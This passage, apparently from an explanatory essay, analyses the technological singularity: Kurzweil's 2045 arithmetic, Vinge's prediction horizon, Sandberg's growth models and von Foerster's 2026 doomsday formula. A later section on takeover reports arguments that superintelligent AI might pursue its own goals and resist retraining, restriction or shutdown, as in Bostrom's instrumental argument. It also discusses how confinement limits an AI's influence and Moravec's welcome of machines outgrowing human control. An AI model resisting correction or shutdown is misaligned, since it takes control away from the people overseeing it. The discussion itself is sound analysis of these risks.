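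In July 2010, Vinge repeated the dates 2005 and 2030 and stood by them. He died on 20 March 2024. As of October 2026, a little over four years of this wider range remain.

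## How did Ray Kurzweil arrive at 2045?

In 2005 Vinge advised a computing conference against believing any trend extrapolation. The same year, *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) dated the singularity to 2045, almost entirely by extending technological trends forty years ahead. Ray Kurzweil is an American inventor who worked on music synthesisers and machines that recognise print and speech, and he has since worked at Google and advised the US Army. By his own account, he took up forecasting in the 1970s because he thought most inventions failed because of bad timing, not because engineers couldn't get them to work. He therefore began to model how fast the underlying technologies were improving.

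### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil calls the pattern he found the law of accelerating returns. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he stated it very broadly: as order increases exponentially, the time between important events gets shorter. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) explains that people use the tools from one stage of technology to build the next, so improvements multiply instead of adding up. His example in Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004) is that engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, then used computers to design later ones. The rate of growth also rises, because people spend more on improving a technology as it gets cheaper and more useful.

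Kurzweil's law accounts for the fact that no single technology grows exponentially for ever. Each method of doing a job, which he calls a paradigm, follows an S-curve. It improves slowly at first, then quickly, then hardly at all as it nears its limits. A new method then takes over, and overall progress continues. He counts five paradigms in computing: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law covers only the fifth, and he expected it to end by 2019, with three-dimensional circuits as the likely successor.

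The measured part of Kurzweil's argument is about the price of computing. He plotted the computing speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. That figure doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by the time he wrote. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he said a mobile phone was a million times cheaper and a thousand times more powerful than the computer he had shared as a student at MIT. That is a billionfold gain per dollar, and he expected another in the next 25 years. The first gain took roughly forty years, or one doubling every 16 months, and the second would need a doubling every ten months, so even this casual forecast depends on the growth rate continuing to rise.

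He also wrote the law down as a small mathematical model. Let V be the computing speed that a dollar buys, and W the accumulated knowledge of how to build computers. Speed is proportional to knowledge (V = aW), and knowledge grows in proportion to speed (dW/dt = bV). Together these give dW/dt = abW, which is ordinary exponential growth. Kurzweil then adds N, the total spending on computing, which grows exponentially as well, so that dW/dt = abNW. Now the growth rate, abN, rises exponentially too, and he calls the result "double" exponential growth. (The final formula in the essay has a slip in it, since it simplifies to a growth rate that rises only in a straight line. The equations themselves do give the double exponential.)

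Kurzweil's calculation depends on b, the amount of new knowledge that a given amount of computing yields, staying constant. If engineers find the easy improvements first, b will fall. Good needed much the same assumption for the fourth step of his argument. Kurzweil defends it by pointing out that computing has already moved from one paradigm to the next four times. That record gives the assumption some support, but it doesn't guarantee that a fifth shift will happen, or that it will happen on schedule.

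### The long-run charts

Kurzweil thinks the law governs every evolutionary process, including life on Earth, and not just computer prices. He also thinks the overall pace of technical change doubles every decade. From this he concludes that the twenty-first century will see about 20,000 years of progress, measured at the pace of the year 2000. Counting each decade at the pace reached at its end gives 20,460 years, which matches his figure, while smooth doubling gives about 14,800. The larger problem is that there is no agreed way to measure a year of progress.

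Kurzweil's best-known evidence is a chart called "Countdown to Singularity". It plots milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer by how long ago each one happened and how long the next took to arrive. Both scales are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the time by ten. The points fall close to a straight line, which Kurzweil interprets as continual acceleration over billions of years.

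Critics object that Kurzweil chose the milestones himself. He responded by combining fifteen lists from other sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The points scattered more, but the trend was the same. The physicist Theodore Modis then grouped the events into 28 clusters, which also followed the trend.

This answers the charge that Kurzweil picked convenient events, but it doesn't rule out a bias shared by all the lists. Suppose someone picks one event from 10 billion years ago, one from a billion, one from 100 million, and so on down to ten years ago. Each gap is then nine-tenths of the time since the earlier event, and the chart shows a perfectly straight line whatever happened in history. Any list with a similar number of events in each tenfold span of time will produce much the same picture. People who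 compile such lists tend to record the recent past in more detail, because they know and care more about it. A scholar in 1800 could have drawn a similar line that ran towards 1800. Modis himself doesn't accept Kurzweil's conclusion, and argues that real growth follows an S-curve and levels off.

The charts are therefore weak evidence. The computing trend is much better evidence, since a calculation per second was the same unit in 1910 as in 2000, and Kurzweil used only that trend to arrive at 2045.

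### The arithmetic behind the date

Kurzweil's calculation starts with the capacity of one human brain, which he puts at about 10¹⁶ calculations per second. Nobody has measured this directly, so he relied on estimates. One came from Hans Moravec, who worked out that the image-processing part of the retina detects about ten million edges and movements a second, and that a computer would need about 100 instructions for each, or a billion instructions a second. The whole brain is about 75,000 times heavier than that part of the retina, so scaling up by weight gives just under 10¹⁴ instructions a second. Other estimates, based on hearing and the cerebellum, came to between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵. Kurzweil chose the higher figure of 10¹⁶ to be cautious.

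The rest is multiplication, which AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs with page references:

1. Ten billion people (10¹⁰) at 10¹⁶ calculations per second each make 10²⁶ for the whole human race.
2. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy a computer that performs 10²⁶ calculations per second, as many as the human race.
3. The world will spend about a trillion dollars a year on computing, which is a billion lots of $1,000.
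4. The computers built in a single year will therefore perform 10³⁵ calculations per second, a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

The multiplication is correct, but the inputs are of very different quality.

| Input | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity of one brain | 10¹⁶ calculations per second | Estimates for small regions, scaled up |
| Number of people | 10¹⁰ | A real count, rounded up |
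| Computing for $1,000 in the mid-2040s | 10²⁶ calculations per second | Past prices, extended by forty years |
| Yearly spending on computing | $10¹² | An assumption; the figure was over $10¹¹ in 2005 |
| Size of gap that counts as a singularity | A billion times human capacity | Kurzweil's choice |

Errors in Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power have relatively little effect on his date, because he expects computing power to grow exponentially. He reckons that underestimating the brain by a factor of a million would delay the date by about fifteen years, and by a factor of a billion, about twenty-one. This is a strength of the method, so long as the growth continues.

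The growth rate matters far more. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s. To get from there to 10²⁶ by 2045, computing per dollar would have to improve a billionfold in about thirteen years, doubling roughly every five months. When he wrote, it was doubling about once a year. At that pace, starting from 2032, $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second in about 2062. He also gave a higher figure for the early 2030s, 10²⁰, which counts specialised chips and idle computers used over the internet. Yearly doublings from there would reach the target in about 2052. So 2045 requires the growth rate itself to keep rising, as it would under the law. His projection had already changed since 2001, when he expected a $1,000 computer to match the human race in about 2049.

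Kurzweil chose 2045 because he expects the computers built that year to be a billion times as powerful as all human brains. By the same arithmetic, the computers built each year would match all living human brains in the early 2030s. Kurzweil says this won't be the singularity, because it won't yet be a profound enough expansion of intelligence. AI Impacts finds it unclear why the events of the early 2030s wouldn't be disruptive enough. It suggests that the billion might make more sense as an upper bound, which would make 2045 the date by which something drastic should have happened, not a best estimate. AI Impacts also points out that Kurzweil compares the human race with the computers built in one year, when he should compare it with all the computers then running. This makes little difference if computers last only a few years.

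### Computation is not intelligence

The sum measures calculations, but Kurzweil describes the result as intelligence. On the website for *The Singularity Is Near*, he says that the "nonbiological intelligence" created in 2045 will be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today. The sum supports this claim only if somebody has worked out how to turn calculations into thought.

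One of Kurzweil's own examples shows why fast computers need the right software. He estimates that the atoms in a one-kilogram rock change state about 10⁴² times every second, vastly more than all human brains together. Yet the rock does no useful computing, because nothing has organised that activity for a purpose.

Kurzweil accepts this, and calls hardware "necessary but not sufficient". In 2005 he expected the software to come mainly from reverse-engineering the brain. Scanner resolution was doubling every year and researchers already had models of a couple of dozen brain regions, so he thought it conservative to expect effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s. AI Impacts notes that he shows this work speeding up but doesn't compare its pace with the hardware's, which leaves open whether the software would be ready in time. As of October 2026, nobody has a working model of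 a whole human brain.

Kurzweil had also described another route, which came much closer to what happened than brain scans did. In 2001 he suggested that developers could train large neural networks to understand language by having them read. He expected computers to read on their own by the 2010s, after which people could have them read all the world's literature. Today's leading AI systems do learn from enormous collections of text.

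### Paul Allen's objection

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves challenged the software step in an October 2011 article for *Technology Review*. They granted that hardware might keep improving, but argued that software for human-level intelligence requires a deep understanding of how minds work, and that such understanding doesn't grow exponentially. The further scientists go into a natural system, the more special cases and new theories they need, so progress slows. Allen and Greaves called this the "complexity brake". They also objected that the law of accelerating returns is only a description of past trends, which could stop, and not a law of physics.

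In his reply in the same magazine, Kurzweil compared his law to the laws of gases. Physicists can't predict the path of one molecule, but they can predict very accurately how the whole gas will behave. Likewise, he argued, individual projects are unpredictable but the overall trend isn't. He had used this comparison for years. One weakness is that the gas laws rely on the average behavior of huge numbers of molecules, while inventors are far fewer, copy one another, and depend on budgets that can be cut.

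His second argument was that the brain can't be as complicated as Allen believed, because its design has to fit in the genome. He estimated in the 2005 book that the genome contains only 30 to 100 million bytes once repetition is removed, less than the program for Microsoft Word. The genome's size does limit how much information the initial design contains. But a short set of instructions can still produce something very hard to understand, and a brain also takes in a great deal of information from the world as it grows.

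Kurzweil also denied that software improves slowly. He cited a government report on one kind of planning problem, which computers solved about 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000. This is a good counterexample to the claim that software never improves exponentially, but mathematicians had already defined the planning problem exactly, and human-level intelligence had no such definition.

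So far, Allen has been more right than Kurzweil about the brain. Data about the brain has grown faster than understanding of it, as the neuroscientist David Linden also predicted when he accused Kurzweil of confusing data collection with insight. The complexity brake has slowed efforts to reach Kurzweil's goal by studying the brain, but it has done much less to slow AI, which has advanced very quickly because developers found that they could train capable systems without first understanding how people think.

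### Human-level AI in 2029, the singularity in 2045

People often confuse Kurzweil's two main dates. He expects AI to reach human level by 2029 and the singularity to come in 2045. On the book's website, an imaginary questioner asks whether machines that match human intelligence are the singularity, and Kurzweil answers, "No, that's just the precursor."

In 2005 he tied the earlier date to the Turing test, in which a judge holds typed conversations with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He has publicly bet that a computer will pass by 2029. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes a much more demanding forecast that he has repeatedly made with the same deadline, of a machine that can "do everything that any human being can do". A machine could fool a judge in conversation without being able to run a laboratory or repair a roof, so the first forecast could come true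 without the second.

Between 2029 and 2045, Kurzweil expects machines to redesign themselves faster and faster while people merge with them. He imagines billions of nanobots, robots about the size of blood cells, travelling through the brain's capillaries and linking its neurons to computers. The biological part of a person's intelligence would stay roughly the same while the artificial part kept doubling, so the artificial part would become larger in the 2030s. By 2045 there would be no clear line between human and machine. None of this follows from the arithmetic about computer prices, because it depends on separate advances in medicine and molecular-scale engineering.

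Vinge's singularity begins when something more intelligent than people appears, and his main concern is that nobody can predict what happens after that. Kurzweil believes that a machine which reaches human level will "necessarily soar past it", so his own forecast would put Vinge's singularity soon after 2029, well before 2045. Kurzweil uses the word for the later period, when change is too fast for unenhanced people to follow, though he says growth will still be finite.

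Kurzweil and Vinge also disagree about how much anyone can know in advance. Kurzweil admits he finds it hard to see past the singularity, but he thinks people can reason about it well enough to make meaningful statements, and his book makes hundreds of them. He says the civilisation that follows will still be human, because the machines will come out of human culture and carry it on. Vinge, who also counted a merger of humans and machines among the routes to the singularity, was far less sure of this. Kurzweil is confident partly because he defines that civilisation as human by its origin, which leaves open whether people alive today would recognise anything of themselves in it.

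### What the 2024 book kept

In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil kept both dates. According to the publisher's summary, he predicts that AI will exceed human intelligence by the end of the 2020s and become superintelligent during the 2030s. He also predicts that by 2045 people will connect their brains directly to AI and become a million times more intelligent. In 2026, Fortune still gave his date for the singularity as around 2045.

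The million-fold figure is new. In 2005 the headline figure was a billion, which compared the intelligence of the machines built in one year with that of the whole human race. A closer comparison is an undated remark in *Machines of Loving Grace*, where he says that by 2045 people "will multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold" by merging with machines. If that billion and the newer million measure the same thing, he has cut the predicted increase by a factor of a thousand without changing the date. At the growth rates in the 2005 book, a thousandfold increase takes about eight years. This suggests that the date now defines the forecast more than the quantity he originally derived it from.

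### How good are his predictions?

Kurzweil often cites his record as a reason to trust his method. In 2010 he reviewed 147 of his predictions for 2009, most of them from the 1999 book. He judged 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct (meaning they came true within a year or two), 17 partly correct and three wrong. The first two groups make up the 86 per cent accuracy rate reported in *Machines of Loving Grace*, which also warns that some independent estimates are much lower.

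Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, organised the best-known independent check. He split the 1999 book's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate them on a scale from true to false. Their ratings, which he published in 2013, were split roughly evenly between true and false. In 2020 he repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019 and a larger group of volunteers, who rated more than half of the statements as plainly false.

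The gap between 86 per cent and about half comes largely from who was judging. Many of the predictions are loosely worded, and a forecaster naturally remembers what he meant and gives himself credit for it, while Armstrong's volunteers had only the text. The volunteers weren't a random sample of experts, and some may have been too strict, but they had less reason to want a particular answer.

Kurzweil's most accurate predictions have been about computer hardware. In 2001 he predicted that supercomputers would reach his estimate of one human brain's computing power by 2010, and Japan's K computer passed 10¹⁶ calculations per second in 2011. His predictions about how people would use the technology have been less accurate. He predicted that by 2009 computers would "disappear", with displays in glasses and contact lenses projecting images directly onto the retina. The components did get smaller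 and cheaper, as he expected, but most people chose to carry a phone rather than wear a display.

Getting half right is a good result for detailed predictions made ten years ahead, and Armstrong thought so too. But the volunteers rated Kurzweil's twenty-year predictions much lower. He made the 2029 forecast thirty years ahead, in his 1999 book, and the 2045 forecast forty years ahead, in his 2005 book. The 2045 date also depends on people accepting nanobots and brain implants into their bodies, and Kurzweil has been least reliable about what people will choose to use.

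## What exactly does the concept predict, and does it include a machine takeover?

People use the word "singularity" for at least three different predictions. Vinge predicted a point after which nobody can foresee what happens, Kurzweil predicted growth along a curve that he thinks anyone can extend, and Good predicted a machine that designs its own successors. None of these predictions includes machines seizing control. Predicting a takeover requires extra premises about what the machines would aim for and whether people could stop them.

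### Three meanings that conflict

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of advanced AI, separated the three meanings in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which supported his work. He called them accelerating change, the event horizon (Vinge's prediction horizon) and the intelligence explosion, and gave each a modest core claim and a strong claim. The core claims, which fit together well, are that technological progress drives further progress, that minds better than ours would make the future stranger than most science fiction, and that such minds could improve themselves.

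The strong claims are incompatible. Under accelerating change, progress follows smooth curves, so forecasters can say roughly when a technology will arrive. Under the event horizon, nobody can predict what a mind more intelligent than ours will do, so the future after its creation is completely unpredictable. Under the intelligence explosion, each improvement leads to more than one further improvement on average, and progress moves at the speed of transistors instead of human brain cells.

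Yudkowsky gave the example of someone who extends Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict what 2099 will be like. That forecast is impossible to make if the strong event-horizon claim is right, and much too slow if the strong explosion claim is right. Kurzweil's 2045 date has the same problem, because he expects human-level machines in 2029 and continues his price trend for sixteen years after that. The two claims also conflict, because if nobody can predict what superhuman minds will do, nobody can be sure that they will keep improving themselves.

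### What would confirm or refute each one

Accelerating change is the easiest to check because it concerns things people already measure. To confirm it, computing power per dollar or total economic output would have to keep growing by a constant or rising percentage. A long slowdown, with no new technology taking over from the old one, would refute it. The strong claim also needs a series of forecasts to come true by their stated dates, and Kurzweil's record falls short of that.

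Economic history gives this view only partial support. The economist Robin Hanson studied estimates of world output over two million years. Sandberg (2009) reports in *An overview of models of technological singularity* that three phases, each with a roughly constant growth rate, fitted the estimates better than a single curve heading for infinity. Output doubled every 224,000 years in the hunting era, every 909 years in the farming era and every 6.3 years in the industrial era. If the phases last for similar numbers of doublings, another jump in the growth rate could come this century, but nobody could predict its date by extending the present curve.

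The prediction horizon is much harder to test. Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, notes that experts are usually weak at long-term forecasting, so a failed forecast proves little. It would be better evidence if forecasters who used to beat simple guesses suddenly lost that advantage in many fields once superhuman systems were at work. If they kept it, at least the strong claim would be wrong.

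A prediction horizon can also arise without any superhuman mind. Sandberg describes a model by Kay Hamacher in which supply and demand keep adjusting to each other. Under some conditions the market becomes chaotic, so that a tiny error about its present state grows exponentially and soon ruins any forecast. Vinge expected the science-fiction writers' problem to spread to other creative work as an early symptom of the singularity. He had heard comic-book writers worry about how to create spectacular effects once ordinary technology could produce anything visible. But the difficulty of writing comics is only weak evidence that superhuman minds are on the way.

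Observers could confirm an intelligence explosion only if AI systems designed successors that brought larger gains, or arrived sooner, while the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stayed the same. Otherwise, extra staff or chips might explain the speed-up. If AI systems took over the design work and each generation still brought smaller gains than the last, that would be strong evidence against an intelligence explosion.

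Yudkowsky compared the explosion to a nuclear chain reaction, which makes the threshold easier to see. If each improvement leads to 0.99 further improvements on average, a chain that starts with one improvement dies out after about 100. If the average is 1.01, the chain can go on indefinitely. Researchers would struggle to measure such a small difference, even though the outcome depends on it.

The sudden arrival of superhuman AI wouldn't be enough to confirm an intelligence explosion either. Sandberg describes a "linear takeover", in which machine intelligence rises at a constant rate from a very low level. ("Takeover" here means only that machines overtake people in ability.) People hardly notice progress far below their own level, and the range of human ability is fairly narrow, so the machines seem to go from useless to brilliant almost at once, even though their progress never speeds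 up as it would in an explosion.

### Nine definitions

The term "singularity" causes confusion because it has several meanings. Sandberg found nine in the literature and regarded accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion leading to superintelligence as the main groups.

| Meaning | What it refers to | What people would observe |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster | Growth keeps its percentage rate or raises it |
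| Self-improving technology | Better tools speed up work on the next tools | Later projects take less time because of earlier ones |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems make themselves smarter still | Each gain in ability brings larger or quicker gains |
| Emergence of superintelligence | Something smarter than people appears | A system beats the best people in nearly every field |
| Prediction horizon | Nobody can foresee what comes next | Good forecasters suddenly lose their skill |
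| Phase transition | Life or society shifts to a new form of organisation | Something of a new kind does what people or institutions did before |
| Complexity disaster | A more connected world gains more but becomes less stable | Instability grows until a crisis changes how the system works |
| Inflexion point | Progress follows an S-curve and reaches its midpoint | Growth peaks and then slows |
| Infinite progress | Progress in some field becomes infinite at a definite date | Nothing, since no instrument can record an infinite quantity |

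Sandberg adds that few people, if any, find the infinite version plausible. The inflexion point is almost the opposite of what most people mean by the singularity, because it is when acceleration ends. D. J. LePoire fitted S-curves to the history of physics and got a midpoint of 1925, so by this definition the singularity in physics happened a century ago. Yudkowsky objected that the inflexion point is only a definition, with no argument about why such a moment would matter or what would follow from it.

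Only the phase transition refers to other intelligences succeeding humanity, and only as one example of a shift to a new form of organisation. Another example, from biology, is the change from single cells to multicellular bodies, in which the cells stopped living independently but did not disappear. Someone who thinks the singularity will be a phase transition could therefore expect people to become parts of a larger system instead of being replaced.

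### One equation, three outcomes

Much of the disagreement about growth comes down to the value of one number. Let x be the level of technology, or of a machine's ability, and suppose that it grows according to

dx/dt = k xᵃ

Here dx/dt is the speed at which x grows, k sets the starting pace, and a measures how strongly the current level of x affects further growth. Doubling x doubles the speed if a is 1 and quadruples it if a is 2. If a is 1/2, doubling x multiplies the speed by only about 1.4, because each advance then helps less than the one before.

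If x starts at 1 and k is 0.1 a year, growth begins at 10 per cent a year in every case. The solutions are (1 + kt/2)² for a = 1/2, eᵏᵗ for a = 1, and 1/(1 − kt) for a = 2.

| Time | a = 1/2 | a = 1 | a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 9 years | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 9.9 years | 2.24 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 10 years | 2.25 | 2.72 | Infinite |

After five years the first two cases differ by only about 5 per cent, which could easily go unnoticed in real measurements. Even in the a = 2 case, growth looks only fairly fast by then. A few years of data therefore aren't always enough to tell which kind of growth is under way.

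Any value of a above 1 leads to infinity after 1/(k(a − 1)) years. With the same k, that takes 20 years if a is 1.5, 100 years if it is 1.1 and 1,000 years if it is 1.01. Sandberg says the most solid finding of his review is that even slightly increasing returns can produce radical growth. The equation supports this, but if a is only just above 1, there would be plenty of time for something else to intervene.

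Kurzweil's double exponential growth lies between the a = 1 case and the infinite ones. In a discussion with Vinge and Hans Moravec, he said that an exponent above 1 was hard to justify in theory. He suggested that growth might depend on knowledge multiplied by its logarithm, which produces extremely fast growth but never reaches infinity. But Sandberg noticed a weakness in Kurzweil's model, which assumes that spending on computers rises at a fixed rate regardless of how knowledge grows. If knowledge also made the world richer and so raised spending on computers, the same model would reach infinity at a definite date.

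Growth also reaches infinity if each design cycle takes half as long as the one before, as in one version of Good's process. If the first cycle takes two years, all the cycles together take 2 + 1 + 0.5 + ..., or four years. The tenth cycle would take about a day and a half, and the twentieth about two minutes.

*The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) presents an early model with this kind of feedback. In the model, AI systems join human computer scientists once they reach roughly human ability, and yearly spending buys more of these systems. The time it takes computing power per dollar to double is inversely proportional to the size of the combined workforce, so twice as many researchers, human and artificial, would halve the doubling time.

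Sandberg calculated how long this model takes to reach infinity, given an initial doubling time of four years. If the initial spending adds artificial researchers equal to the whole human workforce each year, it takes about four and a half years. With a tenth of that spending it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth a little over 21, so a hundredfold budget cut makes the wait less than five times as long. The model's weak point is its assumption that twice as many researchers always make progress twice as fast, when they may duplicate one another's work or wait for the same experiments. These periods also begin only once machines reach near-human ability, which Solomonoff expected between about 2022 and 2076.

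### Why real growth levels off

A real design cycle can't take two minutes if it includes training a new AI model or building a factory. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* separates the feedback loops by their delays. Improving software has the shortest delay, mainly the time needed to train new models, while improving chip production has the longest because it requires new factories.

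Suppose that no cycle can take less than a month. In the halving example, the first five cycles take just under four years, and after that there are twelve cycles a year. If each cycle doubles the machines' ability, they become about 4,000 times more capable every year. That is very fast, but it is exponential growth, so their ability never becomes infinite in a finite time.

Exponential growth can't continue forever either. Nothing travels faster than light, so the volume of space a civilisation can reach grows at most with the cube of time, and any exponential eventually exceeds that. Physics also limits how much information a region of space can hold. Sandberg puts the limit at around 10⁴³ bits for a one-kilogram object about a metre across. He also considers that there may be only so many useful facts about nature to discover, in which case knowledge would follow an S-curve and level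 off.

Growth can be sudden even if a limit keeps it from becoming infinite. Adding a limit of 1,000 times the starting level to the a = 2 case gives dx/dt = 0.1x²(1 − x/1,000). For nearly ten years, x grows almost exactly as it would without the limit. It reaches 100 about two and a half weeks later than it otherwise would, passes 500 soon after the ten-year mark, and reaches 990 within another three weeks. After that it hardly grows at all. People living through this would see nearly all of a thousandfold increase in a few months.

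The impossibility of infinite growth doesn't rule out a singularity. Sandberg points out that theories of gravity also contain infinities. Physicists treat these as a sign that the theory no longer applies there, but they still use it elsewhere. Similarly, the important question about a growth model is how far growth gets before the model fails.

### The doomsday of 13 November 2026

One population forecast had a precise date for its infinity, and the date has now passed. In November 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published a paper in *Science* called "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They had collected 24 estimates of world population, going back to the time of Christ, and fitted this formula to them:

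N = 179,000,000,000 / (2026.87 − t)⁰·⁹⁹

N is the number of people, t is the date in years, and 2026.87 is 13 November 2026. As that date approaches, the bottom of the fraction shrinks towards zero and N rises without limit. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, writes the same model as an equation in which growth depends on population raised to a power of about 2, so it is very close to the a = 2 case.

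Crowding slows growth in many species because the animals compete for food. But people can communicate and work together, so von Foerster and his colleagues assumed that a larger population would be better at overcoming hunger, disease and other dangers, and so would grow faster. Their formula typically came within about 7 per cent of historical population estimates. For 1960 it gives about 2.8 billion people, when the real figure was roughly 3 billion.

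For the middle of 2020, the formula gives 28.6 billion, more than three and a half times the real population of about 7.8 billion. A Russian news article, 7info's *Самый страшный день 2026 года. Возможен конец света*, says the formula predicted over 30 billion for 2020, but it reaches that figure only in October. On doomsday itself, Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, reported that the world's population had passed 8 billion and that many countries were more worried about low birth rates.

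Accounts differ on when the forecast failed. Sandberg writes that population has not fitted the curve since 1970, while the historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the forecast's accuracy faltered around 1993. Willms found that population was still ahead of the formula in 1994. These accounts are easier to reconcile if growth rates and totals are considered separately. In 1970 the formula gave about 3.3 billion people, but the actual population was about 3.7 billion. Population growth then began to slow while the formula's growth rate kept rising, but the formula's total still took more than twenty years to catch up with the real one. By 1990 the formula required growth of about 2.7 per cent a year, and actual growth was under 2 per cent. The forecast's main assumption had therefore already failed by the early 1990s, even though a comparison of totals would have made the forecast look excellent.

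The exact day was partly a joke. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, and that the paper gave a margin of error of five and a half years either way. MacEachern writes in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* that von Foerster had trained as a magician and never broke character when he defended the article. Luis Rocha, who discussed the paper with him, argues in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026) that von Foerster didn't expect the disaster to happen, and that his real point was that people should control population growth themselves instead of waiting for the planet's limits to do it.

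People had fewer children, which the formula did not allow for, and population growth slowed long before people ran out of space. Growth can therefore level off far below any physical limit because people change their behaviour. The slowdown also shows that a good fit to two thousand years of estimates guarantees little about the next sixty.

The failure doesn't refute every forecast of accelerating technology. The systems theorist Francis Heylighen argues that smaller families put more education and care into each child, so technology can keep advancing even as population growth slows. AI might also stop slower population growth from holding technology back, since copying a trained machine takes much less time than raising and educating a person. Sandberg concludes that if mental work becomes cheap to copy, extremely rapid growth is likely to follow. Computers, energy, money and the amount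 of useful work available to the copies would then limit that growth.

### Takeover is a further claim

A prediction of rapid change leaves open who benefits from it. Fisher and Severini treat the question of whether AI will transform society as coming before the question of whether the change will help or harm people. Even a firm yes to the first gives no answer to the second. To get from superintelligence to a machine takeover, a person has to accept three more premises:

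- The systems pursue goals of their own.
- Those goals conflict with human interests.
- People cannot correct the systems, by retraining them, restricting them or switching them off.

A machine could pursue a goal without feelings or human desires. It would only need to keep choosing actions that led towards some result, even after its users had stopped asking for it. Bostrom argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without being switched off, so a machine might resist its makers even if it had no desire for power itself. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has long disputed the claim that intelligence leads to domination. He argues that the drive to dominate came from evolution and that engineers need not build it into machines. This is a stronger objection to the idea that machines would seek power for its own sake than to Bostrom's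 argument, which doesn't rely on such a drive.

A machine having different goals from people doesn't guarantee a conflict. A company and its supplier want different things and usually settle their differences through contracts. The danger arises if the machine can achieve its goal only by taking something people need, or if its designers specified the goal badly and it pursues what they wrote instead of what they meant. How likely this is depends on how well engineers can shape and check a machine's goals, which none of the growth models addresses.

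The premise that people can't correct the systems is the one most closely connected to the intelligence explosion, because faster progress would give people less time to notice a problem and respond. Besides intelligence, a system needs some way to affect the world, such as money, computer access, control of equipment or people willing to help it. Confining a system reduces these opportunities but also makes it less useful. There is little point in building a system if nobody ever acts on what it produces, and if people do act on it, the system has some influence outside. Good avoided the problem by making it a condition that the machine be docile.

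The chance of a takeover also depends on all three premises being true. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that superintelligent systems will have goals of their own, a 50 per cent chance that such goals would seriously conflict with ours, and a 40 per cent chance that people would then be unable to correct them. Multiplying these gives a 12 per cent chance of takeover. The numbers are invented, and another person could reasonably choose much higher or lower ones. Even someone certain that superintelligence was coming would have to estimate all three.

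The strong version of the prediction horizon, which says nobody can know what superhuman minds will do, makes a confident forecast of takeover harder to defend. This may be one reason Vinge presented extinction as a possibility, alongside much better outcomes. A takeover could also happen without a singularity, if people gradually gave machines so many decisions that they could no longer take back control, even though the machines weren't improving very fast. Butler's 1863 letter describes something like this.

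People who expect superintelligence disagree about which of the three premises will hold, and sometimes about whether losing control would be bad.

| Expected outcome | Who argues for it | View of the premises |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover | Yudkowsky, on the present course of AI development | Accepts all three and expects human extinction |
| Merger | Kurzweil | Denies that people and machines will remain separate sides with conflicting goals |
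| Welcome succession | Moravec | Accepts that machines will outgrow human control, but regards them as humanity's descendants |
| Benefit under control | LeCun | Expects engineers to build machines whose goals keep them under human direction |

Many people who warn about takeover think it is likely enough to worry about but aren't convinced it will happen. Fisher and Severini describe the statement on AI extinction risk that the Center for AI Safety published in May 2023, which the leading AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton signed. Hinton has attributed the difference between optimists and pessimists to temperament, and said that he worries because he is "mildly depressed". The investor Marc Andreessen calls the pessimists naive or self-interested, but neither his explanation nor Hinton's shows whether the premises behind the takeover warnings are true.

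Kurzweil's merger avoids a conflict between humans and machines only if people become part of the machines early enough. If AI reaches superhuman ability while brain implants are still experimental, humans and machines would remain separate for a time, and his own schedule leaves a gap of about sixteen years. He would then need some other reason to expect them to get along.

Moravec's position comes closest to takeover. In *Mind Children* (1988), he described intelligent robots as the children of our minds and expected them to inherit the future, much as ordinary children outlive their parents. Humans would lose control of what happened next, which is how the pessimists define a takeover. He and the pessimists disagree partly about whether people would hand over control willingly, but mostly about values. Moravec thought it good for our creations to carry on and surpass us, even if biological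 humans did not carry on. Someone who cares about the people alive at the time could accept his whole forecast and still call it a disaster.

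## How strong is the case that it will happen?

Whether machines will far surpass people, and how suddenly, depends mostly on the fourth step of Good's argument, that better designers keep finding better designs fast enough to speed the process up. Philosophers have argued about that step for years, and economists have expressed it as a numerical condition. Figures that AI companies published in 2026 show AI doing a fast-growing share of AI research, but nobody has yet shown that the process can keep speeding up by itself.

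### Chalmers's four lines

In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers split Good's argument into premises that people can accept or reject one at a time. He wrote "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument runs:

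1. There will be AI before long, absent defeaters.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, absent defeaters.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after, absent defeaters.
4. Therefore there will be AI++ before too long, absent defeaters.

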